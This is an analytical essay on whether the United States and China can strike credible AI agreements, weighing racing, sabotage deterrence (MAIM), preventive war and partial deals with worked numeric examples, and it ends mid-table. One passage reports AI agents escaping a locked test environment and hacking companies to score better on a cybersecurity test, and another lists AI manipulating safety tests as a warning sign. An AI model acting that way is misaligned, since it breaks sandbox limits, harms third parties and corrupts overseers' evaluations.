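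That total depends on assumptions that may not hold. A leader could dominate its rival without governing it, by disarming it, forbidding it to build advanced AI, and leaving local officials to collect the taxes. AI could also do much of the watching and policing that once took large numbers of soldiers and informers. More capable AI makes the advantage more likely to be decisive and domination less wasteful, so an assessor shouldn't combine a very high π with today's occupation costs.

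Domestic institutions could penalize the leader for breaking its word, but only if they can stop officials who expect to gain from the concentrated power that Katzke and Futerman warn about.

Patell and Guest describe gaps in how American institutions supervise military and covert action. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who uses force without prior approval to report to Congress within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. Yet the government argued that its 2011 air strikes on Libya weren't "hostilities" under the resolution. A 2014 reform bill would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict, defined partly as a combat operation by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers in the field and end well within a week. Covert action is even harder to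 supervise, because a president can limit some reports to eight congressional leaders and renew the secrecy after 180 days.

It seems defensible to estimate the leader's permanent losses at 1 or 2 out of 10. Losses of 3.3 would require a costly occupation or a lasting break with most of the world, and a sufficiently capable AI might spare the leader both. The prospect of these losses therefore does much more to support an agreement when π is around 60% than when dominance is certain.

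### Why a leader can't simply buy trust

If the leader would otherwise lose too little by breaking its word, it could try to add to that loss, or to show that it has no wish to dominate. Patell and Guest examine both approaches in *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026). Their worst case is "trampling", in which the leader uses a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. They see two obstacles to a believable promise not to trample.

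One difficulty has been called the power-shift problem. Other states can still hurt the United States today, so its current behavior may not show how it would act once they no longer could. Penalties would also lose their force, because a fine that looks ruinous now would be a minor expense if AI made the American economy many times larger.

The other problem, known as the type-shift problem, is that the leader's intentions can change between making the promise and becoming dominant. Patell and Guest show that if a restrained leader has a probability p of becoming aggressive, its rival avoids war only when p is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being trampled.

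In the baseline example, an even split is worth 5 to the rival and war is worth 4, so the rival loses 1 by going to war. If the leader shares today's benefit and then takes everything, the rival gets only 0.5, which is 4.5 less than the even split. The rival can therefore tolerate up to about a 22% chance (1/4.5) that the leader turns aggressive.

In the baseline case, an aggressive leader would copy any sacrifice that a restrained one would make in advance, such as scrapping a fleet or paying for a foreign disease programme. A restrained leader expects 5 from an even split and 4 from war, so it would sacrifice at most 1 to avoid an attack. An aggressive leader also expects 4 from war, but it expects 9.5 if it avoids an attack, from half of today's benefit and all of the rest, so it would sacrifice up to 5.5. Spreading the sacrifice over time makes no difference if the leader has to make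 it whatever it does.

A large enough penalty for breaking the promise avoids this problem. For an even split when dominance is certain, the penalty plus the waste from domination itself would have to total 5. If domination wastes 2, the penalty would have to be 3.

The most familiar penalty is a damaged reputation. A government that has publicly promised to respect other countries' sovereignty may lose support at home, or find that nobody abroad believes its next promise. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which found that such penalties can make assurances credible. But they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state could ignore them. The United States would still be worse off ruling as a tyrant than prospering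 as a country others admired, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to make it keep its word.

Rivals may also find American declarations hard to reconcile. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy as saying that AI "will decide the future of military power". A Chinese official who read that alongside a pledge of restraint would have to guess which one would guide policy after a breakthrough.

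### How doubt makes reassurance easier

The difficulties are greatest if the rival is certain of both the leader's future power and its bad intentions, but a real rival would probably doubt both. With the baseline figures, a rival that is sure the leader will become dominant accepts an even split only if it puts the chance of abuse at 22% or less. If it thinks dominance is only 60% likely, it can tolerate a 37% chance of abuse if the leader does become dominant. The rival in the first section, which put the overall danger at one in eight, would accept an even split.

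Doubt about how long the advantage would last also helps. Patell and Guest note that a rival that expects to catch up needs the leader to show restraint only until then. If the rival expected to get nothing for five periods and then recover its half, it would lose 1.8 from abuse instead of 4.5, and could tolerate a 54% chance of abuse. This assumes that the rival survives the five periods. A leader that knew its advantage was temporary would also have a strong reason to use it to stop the rival from recovering.

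Patell and Guest propose measures that range from ordinary policy to speculation. The United States could hold regular talks with its adversaries, appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and give Congress more oversight of secret AI-derived weapons and of decisions to use force. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the specifications that guide their models' behaviour, and future chips might block some dangerous capabilities. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or systems that automatically disable its own military data centres if it struck first. A determined leader might retake the chips, fool the weapons' sensors or secretly build replacements without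 the limits. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the speculative measures today.

They think a combination of major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs might, with difficulty, make a promise credible even to a rival that is very confident the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to trample its interests. The measures could be particularly effective with a rival that has realistic doubts, because reassurance only has to lower its fear below the point at which it would attack. They don't claim that restraint is the best available strategy, only that governments should weigh it against the others.

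The examples support that distinction. Lowering a rival's estimate of abuse from 30% to 20% would be enough to make an even split acceptable if dominance were certain, and several modest measures together might achieve that. Lowering it from 90% to 20% is a much larger task, and Patell and Guest don't measure how much any of their devices would change a real government's estimate. Some could even backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might lead Beijing to think such weapons are close, so the United States would do better to adopt the rules before it has the weapons.

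## Comparing an agreement with racing and prevention

An adviser who recommends against signing has to recommend an alternative, which can fail too. A government should judge an agreement and its alternatives by what it can expect from each, including the chance that it goes wrong. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* compares possible futures in roughly this way. The value of a race is the chance that its winner can control the AI, multiplied by how good a world run by that winner would be. A joint slowdown probably gives researchers a better chance of controlling AI, but the parties then have to share the future. A policy of sabotage might bring about such a slowdown, but it might also lead to nuclear war. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still rank these options differently if one of them thinks a future shared with China would be much worse.

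### Racing for a democratic lead

Supporters of racing argue that the worse mistake for a democracy is to keep its promise and find out too late that its rival didn't, because it may never get a second chance. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold takes seriously the prospect that a dominant China would become "an unshakable totalitarian regime". He also thinks that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, which would make it easier for Beijing to hide a violation. Supporters of racing also expect that a democratic winner would still have to deal with voters, courts and allies, and might leave other countries alone even if nobody could force it to. For them, a lead would protect a democracy if its rival broke a promise that nobody could check. Amodei's call in 2024 for democracies to seek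 military superiority through AI follows similar reasoning.

In the baseline example, the United States would win an open race seven times in ten, and the race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing is worth 7 × 0.85 = 5.95 to the United States, while an even split is worth 4.75. The United States would therefore race even if it were certain that China would keep its word.

But these figures assume that China does not attack before the race ends. Suppose instead that it does so with probability a, and that the war destroys 80% of everything at stake, leaving the United States with 1. Racing is then worth 5.95 − 4.95a, which is less than the agreement if a is above 24%. If the war is nuclear and the United States values that outcome at −10, racing is worth less than the agreement if a is above 7.5%. These thresholds rise to 33% and 10% if the agreement carries a 10% chance that China cheats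 and wins, leaving the United States only its half of today's benefit.

Patell and Guest make a similar point without numbers. A preventive war against a near-equal would be extremely damaging to the United States even with a good chance of winning, so reassuring China could serve American interests. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. They also warn that frightened governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

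In Perry World House's collection, Fearon argues that a race for AI is hard to justify whether its powers are vast or limited. If AI could do anything physics allows, no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it, so racing to get it first would make little sense. If its powers are limited and nuclear deterrence survives, being first wouldn't bring a sudden military leap that would justify a panicked race. This argument leaves out the middle case, in which AI can't defeat a nuclear arsenal but could decide a war over Taiwan. A lead would be worth having then, but states have long competed for such advantages while negotiating about greater dangers.

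In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race might be more stable. She thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when each state has to guess what the other can do. But she also wants the race to be transparent, which rivals would probably have to arrange between themselves, so her argument supports at least a limited agreement. Brundage disagrees about speed because he expects competitors in a hurry to cut corners on safety and security.

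Winning the race might not end the danger of war either. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that states are more likely to launch a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. If they are right, a democratic winner would have to choose between attacking its rivals and letting them catch up. A government that wouldn't attack should expect to lose its lead, and might then need the agreement it had refused, possibly on worse terms.

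### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state could stop a rival instead of outrunning it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a strategy based on this idea in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists, staying competitive, and deterring rival states. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. States should expect others to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, and that expectation should discourage them from trying.

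The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which a country that suffers an attack can still destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, states instead act against a project before it produces superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who was responsible, because the risk of losing a project can itself deter the owner.

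Possible measures range from covertly interfering with a model's training to physically attacking data centres and the power plants that supply them. Delaney also lists killing researchers and using nuclear weapons, but considers the extreme measures far less likely than the mild ones.

The researchers who proposed MAIM expect it to arise without a treaty. States have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. Their intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on foreign technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they don't need new instructions. AI projects are also easy targets for now. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing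 so would slow its AI work.

The same conditions could also produce a chaotic series of attacks. To make the standoff more stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, begin with mild responses, avoid fortifying their own projects in ways that look like escalation, and let others check what they are doing. They hope MAIM could hold off superintelligence for some years while states build something easier to verify, so they see prevention partly as a way to reach an agreement.

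### Whether the threat would work

The first serious objection is that sabotage may not deter anyone. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, criticised MAIM on the grounds that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project others wreck, so it might as well continue. Suppose that, in the baseline, the leader gets 5 from an even split if it stops, 5 if it continues and is successfully sabotaged, and all 10 if the sabotage fails. Continuing is then worthwhile if there is any chance that the sabotage fails. If successful sabotage leaves the leader with only 4, the threat deters it provided that sabotage succeeds at least five times in six.

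Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to press ahead. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, might switch to less alarming research methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but in making it they concede that the threat may not prevent one.

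**Progress is hard to observe.** Foreign agencies can count chips and data centres, but Arnold, a contributor to AI Frontiers, thinks new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its US competitors. An agency could also overestimate a rival's progress, for example by taking chips stockpiled for a national cloud service as evidence of a secret project. A government that fears its rival will make this mistake and attack may strike first.

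False alarms are a problem even for good intelligence services. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 5% chance of being close to superintelligence in any given year. Analysts notice nine out of ten real cases but also raise an alarm in one out of ten years when nothing is happening. If they raise an alarm this year, the chance that it is real is

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 32%

A government that always acted on these alarms would attack a harmless project about two times out of three. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that poor visibility is the source of the danger, but a policy of acting on alarms still makes each false alarm more harmful.

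**The thresholds are unclear.** Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* contrasts this with MAD, where the trigger is an unmistakable nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the main trigger, but the line between AI that helps with research and AI that does all of it could be very hard to see from abroad. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether states could monitor such red lines. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) suggests that particular military uses of AI may be easier to deter than its development, since nobody can yet describe the forbidden capability or list reliable signs that a state is close to it.

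Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats often work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the threshold is. But a rival knows when it is shutting down a power grid, whereas an AI company could approach recursion by automating one task after another, without ever making a decision that its government recognised as dangerous.

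**Research can disperse.** According to AI Frontiers, a dozen or more American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are much more concentrated. They and Mazarr may have different aims in mind, because a saboteur could delay one enormous training run by damaging a few buildings but would have to do far more to stop a whole industry. Dispersal would take time and money, but a state that began early would make both sabotage and later inspections harder.

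**Attacks may escalate.** A strike on data centres might also cripple banks, hospitals or military systems that depend on them, and so look like the start of a wider war. Delaney notes that the United States apparently couldn't tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with small acts of sabotage, to give both sides time to negotiate. That helps only if the leader is still some way from superintelligence, since a leader that reached it before the heavier attacks began might be able to block them.

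### How costly a war has to be

These objections concern sabotage, but the original adviser also thinks that the rival might go to war. The baseline gives an exact condition. If a fully decisive advantage is certain, the leader's best credible offer is 1. Let c be the share of all value that a war would destroy. A rival with an even chance of winning expects 5(1 − c) from fighting, so it prefers war when

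5(1 − c) > 1

The rival prefers war to the leader's best offer until c reaches 80%. If war destroyed half of everything, fighting would still be worth 2.5 to the rival, more than twice that offer. The threshold is lower for a weaker rival. A rival with a one in four chance of winning would stop preferring war once c reached 60%. With a one in ten chance, it could expect at most 1 from fighting and would have no reason to attack even if war destroyed nothing.

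Nuclear powers may well meet the 80% condition. To win everything at stake, one of them would have to defeat the other, and a government facing defeat could still destroy its enemy's largest cities, leaving the winner with little worth having. As discussed earlier, even advanced AI might not remove that danger.

However, a government that fears for its survival may accept some risk of nuclear war while hoping to stay below the nuclear threshold. It would then compare domination with sabotage that might escalate, rather than with a full war.

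Suppose that sabotage works half the time and permanently restores the balance of power. If it fails, the rival keeps its half of today's benefit and then loses everything. Without escalation, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 to the rival, well above the leader's best offer of 1. If escalation brought a nuclear war that left the rival with 0.25, the attempt would be worth making as long as the chance of escalation were below 70%. If the rival counted nuclear war as −10, the limit would be 14%. The limit therefore depends mostly on how much worse the rival's leaders think nuclear war is than foreign domination.

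Permanent success is a generous assumption. If sabotage gave the rival only two more periods with half of the benefit, a success would be worth 1.36 and the whole attempt 0.93. The rival would then do better to accept the leader's best offer, even if sabotage carried no risk of escalation. It could repeat the sabotage, but with a 2% chance of nuclear war each time, the chance of war over 20 rounds would be 33%. Prevention therefore looks better as a way to gain time for a settlement than as a permanent policy.

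### Estimates of preventive war

Burdette and Demelash rate the probability of preventive war as low in absolute terms, and a later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion. They consider an attack most likely when leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, conditions that Clark (2025) highlights in *Import AI 430*. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma because officials need to understand powerful AI to govern it, but explaining its potential to them could make an attack more likely.

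Delaney is more worried, and gives figures for three steps:

- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that set American AI back by six months or more.
- If it does, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will give way.

The chance that all three steps happen is about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI substantially. The same figures imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese attacks, and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. The last case wouldn't necessarily lead to war, because the United States might respond by moving its projects underground. But a 17% chance is alarmingly high if racing is supposed to be the safe choice.

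Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and Burdette at opposite ends of the debate, but the two differ partly because they are predicting different things. Covert sabotage could become common while open war remained very unlikely, much as states now hack one another constantly without going to war. All of these figures are judgements about something that has never happened, so a government should check whether its choice would change if they were off by a factor of two or three. In the racing example, the chance of war had to reach 24% to favour the agreement if war gave the United States a payoff of 1, but only 7.5% if it counted nuclear war as −10. A government that thinks nuclear war would be that bad could therefore prefer an agreement without accepting the pessimists' estimates.

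So far, neither government seems to be preparing for the extreme case. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most reports on Chinese thinking find no sign that China expects to be at a profound disadvantage soon.

### What else a rival can do

Instead of racing or attacking, a rival can also acquiesce, accepting the leader's advance and relying on its own existing strength. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 and the two countries came to accept each other's arsenals. Acquiescing is easiest for a state that doubts whether the advantage will be decisive. A rival may also expect the leader to find domination too much trouble, or to prefer to use its new wealth for other things.

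**Hedging** means preparing to survive the leader's success. A nuclear state could add decoys and protect its command systems. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a version for the United States, which they call AGI Rideout. It would make the country's AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. Mazarr proposes a similar programme for society as a whole, including better cybersecurity and plans for operating through disruption. He sees it as closer to the Cold War balance than MAIM is, because that balance depended on each side being able to survive a first strike and retaliate.

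A rival might also **catch up** later, for example by stealing the leader's weights, a possibility that Wildeford raises as well. If it expects to lose its share for five periods and then recover it, waiting is worth 3.2. That is only a little less than the 4 it could get from a war that destroyed just 20% of everything. The prospect of recovery therefore greatly reduces how destructive a war has to be before the rival prefers peace:

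| What the rival does instead of fighting | Value to the rival | War is worse if it destroys more than |
|---|---|---|
| Takes half of today's benefit, then accepts domination | 0.5 | 90% |
| Takes all of today's benefit, then accepts domination | 1 | 80% |
| Waits, with an even chance of recovering its half after five periods | 1.8 | 63% |
| Keeps an even split, with an even chance that the leader never becomes dominant | 2.75 | 45% |
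| Waits, sure of recovering its half after five periods | 3.2 | 37% |

Weaker states can **ally** with a leader in return for protection and access to its technology, or pool their own resources. Vaynman and Volpe, in Perry World House's collection, suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. An alliance gives a small state some influence over the leader, but may not protect it much if the leader's project is dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the leader's allies to fear a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, because they would suffer too if the leader lost control.

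These choices weaken the adviser's conclusion in different ways. Hedging and catching up both make an agreement less necessary as well as less risky, so a state that can do either may refuse to concede much for a deal. China can do both, while Russia, with a large nuclear arsenal and a weak AI industry, can hedge far more easily than it can catch up.

### When a threat enforces an agreement

Racing and sabotage can also serve as penalties within an agreement. If two states promise not to acquire a decisive advantage, each can threaten to start building again, or to disrupt the other's project, if the other breaks the promise. These threats could partly make up for the lack of a court to enforce the agreement.

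The threat to resume racing is credible because a state usually wants to race if its rival does. But a return to racing would hurt the two sides unequally. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, two equal rivals would each get 4.25 from an open race, slightly less than the 4.75 each gets from the agreement. A leader with a 70% chance of winning would get 5.95 from the race, so it might welcome the agreement's collapse. The weaker side therefore needs another penalty to deter the leader, and sabotage may be the only one available.

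A threat of sabotage has to be limited to be credible. China might disable a data centre to stop an American violation, but Washington would have good reason to doubt a threat to start a nuclear war over it. The sabotage also has to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Otherwise the earlier objection still applies, because a state loses nothing by trying to cheat.

Lonergan, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, adds that a threat must come with reassurance. The threatened state has to believe that it will be left alone if it complies. A state that might be sabotaged even if it complies has more reason to cheat. In the earlier example of a harsh response, a caught cheat was left with 2 and compliance was worth a certain 5, so cheating was the better choice when its chance of success was above 37.5%. Suppose instead that a state that complies still faces a 30% chance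 of sabotage, through error or bad faith, which would also leave it with 2. Compliance is then worth only 4.1, and cheating is better when its chance of success is above 26%.

An enforcer could also lose its partner's trust by continuing to build AI while sabotaging others' projects. Delaney expects this to provoke escalation, but thinks a China frightened enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own. An agreement could explicitly trade those limits for limits on American projects.

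An agreement could also make the threat more accurate. In the false-alarm example, only 32% of alarms were real. If inspections cut false alarms from one in ten quiet years to one in a hundred, and analysts still caught nine in ten real cases, 83% of alarms would be real. With a written limit on training or automated research, each state would also know what it must not do, which it can't learn from a vague threat against "superintelligence".

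The threat of sabotage could still undermine inspections. Inspectors need to know where the data centres are, but the same information would help a saboteur choose targets. If governments expect sabotage, they may hide or disperse their projects, and inspectors will then see less. Some forms of protection, such as backup power and spare equipment, avoid this conflict because they protect a site without hiding it. However, they also make sabotage a weaker threat against a government that cheats.

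The time the parties would have to respond also matters. If a violation takes months to produce a decisive advantage, they can require inspectors to confirm it and give the accused state a chance to stop before anyone acts. If it could take only days, a state that waited for this procedure might respond too late, so it would be tempted to sabotage the accused state's AI work before the violation was confirmed. Negotiators who want threats to support an agreement therefore have to set its limits well short of the point at which one side could gain a decisive advantage within days.

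## Finding partial agreements that hold without a full bargain

A partial agreement survives if a state that breaks it gains little before the others can respond. This can happen because the violation takes months to produce an advantage, which gives other states time to respond, or because the advantage is so small that they hardly need to.

The baseline figures show how much this helps. A state does better by cheating when its chance of success is above

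(value of complying − value if caught) / (value if it succeeds − value if caught)

For a promise not to acquire a decisive advantage, this limit was one in six. Suppose instead that two states promise only to tell each other about serious AI accidents. A state that hid an accident might gain 0.1 by avoiding embarrassment if the secret held, and lose 0.3 in cooperation if the truth came out. It would then hide the accident only if it were more than 75% sure of keeping the secret, so the promise needs hardly any inspection.

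Partial agreements differ greatly in how much trust they require. The table starts with those that ask least.

| Agreement | What it protects | What a cheat gains | How cheating would show | What remains if it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices and crisis channels | Both sides, from mistaking an accident for an attack | Less embarrassment, or a few hours of confusion | Victims complain, staff leak, nobody answers the phone | Contacts, and each side's own monitoring |
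| Bans on particular uses | One boundary, such as human control of nuclear launches | Usually a narrow military edge | Often only through spies, defectors or actual use | Each side's own reasons to avoid the use |
| Warning signs with prepared responses | Time to act before a dangerous capability exists | Some months of extra progress | Test results or computing use that don't match declarations | Shared measurements, and plans that each side can carry out alone |
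| Technology sharing | The trailing side's ability to compete | A larger lead, or a secret chance of overtaking | Missed deliveries, or products better than the shared technology | The knowledge already handed over |
| Verified slowdowns | Time for safety research | A lead that might become decisive | Undeclared chips, unexplained power use, workers who talk | Safety research, and many idle chips on both sides |

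### Incident notices and crisis channels

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI revealed the incident on July 21, 2026. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether this was an American attack. A prompt notice from Washington would have helped. Washington would have gained little by hiding the incident, because the bank would probably have noticed the break-in, and silence would have made an accident look deliberate. A state could use such notices to pass off a real attack as an accident, but other states would soon stop believing that excuse.

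Modest arrangements of this kind can outlast larger ones. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

A notice still has to reach the right person. Norway warned Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the warning never got to the radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. A channel is also useless if one side won't answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel that Trump and Xi set up in September could fail in the same way.

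Notices about unreleased models would do more to sustain mutual restraint than notices about accidents. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms and finds that restraint is harder to sustain when a company's internal progress stays hidden longer, because the company can build a larger lead before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh think their model might also apply to the United States and China. But a government that reports its best unreleased model also reveals how far ahead it is, which may frighten its rival more than reassure it.

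### Bans on particular uses

A ban is easiest to keep when each side would mostly want to obey it anyway. A government that lets software launch its nuclear weapons could destroy itself through a programming error, so it gains little by secretly breaking a promise to leave a person in charge of launches. This self-interest matters because inspectors could hardly check a nuclear command system without learning how to attack it.

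A ban on hacking those command systems would protect more but be much harder to rely on. A state that had secretly planted software in its rival's systems might disable part of the rival's deterrent in an afternoon, and the rival might find out only when it tried to use its weapons. Although the ban is narrow, breaking it could leave the rival unable to punish the cheat, so each side would still have to protect its systems as if the ban didn't exist.

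The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The violation lasted more than 15 years, but it never let the Soviet Union dominate anyone, since the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A ban on something that could bring dominance could not rely on retaliation to limit the harm from an undetected violation.

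### Warning signs with prepared responses

Governments could also agree in advance on when to slow or stop AI development. Wagman thinks Washington and Beijing will not settle on a permanent limit on how fast AI develops, but might agree on signs that a catastrophic capability is getting close. These signs could include AI doing much more of AI research by itself, more skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual jumps in computing use. If the signs appeared while safeguards were lagging, specified kinds of development would slow down or stop. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance makes sense.

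Such a promise is easy to make, but officials in a country close to a breakthrough will have every reason to interpret the signs leniently. Both sides therefore need to run the same tests, and the first response should be small enough that nobody is tempted to avoid it. The signs must also come early. If a threshold is three months short of the dangerous capability at today's pace, and AI research then speeds up fourfold, the warning time falls to about three weeks.

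IFP proposes a response that would cost companies less than a halt. When automated research crosses a threshold set in advance, companies would have incentives to move researchers and chips to safety work, to defences against AI misuse, or to selling existing AI more widely. They could keep earning money, so they would have more reason to comply. But a company could move its chips back just as easily. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its own training after the July incident, which shows that companies can stop suddenly, but OpenAI made that decision alone and after it had already had an accident.

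### Sharing technology

A trailing state that gives up the pursuit of the most powerful AI will want something in return. In a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a deal in which the leader pays with knowledge. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries to run them safely.)

In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that hurts both states. Every discovery brings some ordinary benefit. One will also bring transformative AI, but nobody knows in advance which. The state that gets transformative AI first makes a lasting gain, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

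Under the deal, the trailing state stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, the leader hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. If both keep to it, the leader is sure to finish first, the trailing state gets technology without paying for research, and fewer accidents happen because only one side is experimenting.

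Payments often can't sustain an agreement the way shared knowledge can. A leader that pays its rival not to race keeps moving ahead, until the rival is too far behind to race and the leader has no more reason to pay. The rival expects this, so it plans to rejoin the race just before that point. The leader then plans to stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until the deal fails from the start. A single large payment is no better, because the rival can take it and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the rival a fixed distance behind, so its threat to resume racing is as strong in the tenth year as in the first. Payments can still work in some versions of the model, for instance when discoveries come slowly.

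As the gap between the two states grows, the leader becomes surer of winning a race and less willing to share, while the trailing state becomes less hopeful of winning and more willing to accept a deal. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. At one, the trailing state prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader does.

This narrow range appears when ordinary AI progress is so valuable that the trailing state would keep researching however far behind it was. If ordinary progress is worth less, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because a distant rival gives up or accepts the leader's terms. If it is worth too much, no gap prevents one. Higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager lowered the harm of losing from 4 to 1 in their example, the leader no longer shared at any gap, because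 it did not fear a race enough.

The deal can sometimes hold without good inspections. If the leader can't see whether the trailing state is researching in secret, the deal can still hold, provided that transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely and severe. If the trailing state can't see the leader's discoveries, the two can agree on transfers at fixed dates.

Stafford and Trager compare this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The early American and Soviet drafts only restricted the spread of nuclear weapons, and states without them refused to accept that without getting something in return. The final 1968 text promised them civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The evidence that sharing technology kept this number low is mixed, since some studies find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek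 nuclear weapons, and alliances also kept many states from wanting them.

The model is seriously limited for the adviser's problem because in it the trailing state accepts that the leader will reach transformative AI first, and the leader keeps the last discovery for itself. A rival that expects this discovery to make the leader dominant would be accepting slow defeat in return for good technology along the way. The deal therefore suits middle powers, or technologies that would not make the leader dominant, much better than it suits China.

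In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law and AI, Goldstein and Salib (2025) go further and consider sharing the best models themselves. A model is computer code, which costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader could close the gap at once by sharing its model. If both always had the same model, neither could gain a decisive advantage from owning the best one. But the leader could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. The rival could test the model it received, but those tests would not show whether the leader had kept a better one.

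Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving it enough money and talent to stay ahead of everyone else. The two countries would get their own versions of each model and roughly equal computing power to run them. The joint laboratory would reassure both sides only while it was the best in the world, so each government would still have to check that the other had no better system elsewhere. An agreement on who builds the best AI and how much of it each country can run is also close to a full bargain.

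### Slowdowns that either side can reverse

A pause requires more trust than any other partial agreement, because a secret programme could overtake a rival that had stopped. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a pause can hold only if detecting a violation and responding to it together take less time than a cheat needs to catch up.

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The reason is that most of its early progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and this source dries up as the gap closes. If both kinds of progress run at constant rates, the catch-up time is

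ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. With δ at 0.132, and learning at first 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, the formula gives ln(4.9) / 0.132, or 12 months.

The time a country would need to catch up by cheating shrinks during the pause, even while both sides comply. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster from the beginning. A country that starts cheating after one year of the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months.

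In an illustrative timeline, the leader takes three months on average to discover a secret programme, one month to confirm it, one to demand that it stop, and two to restart its own research, for a total of seven months. The last column of the table assumes that discovery is equally likely each month.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs | Months to spare if discovery takes exactly three | Chance that the cheat finishes first if discovery takes three on average |
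|---|---|---|---|
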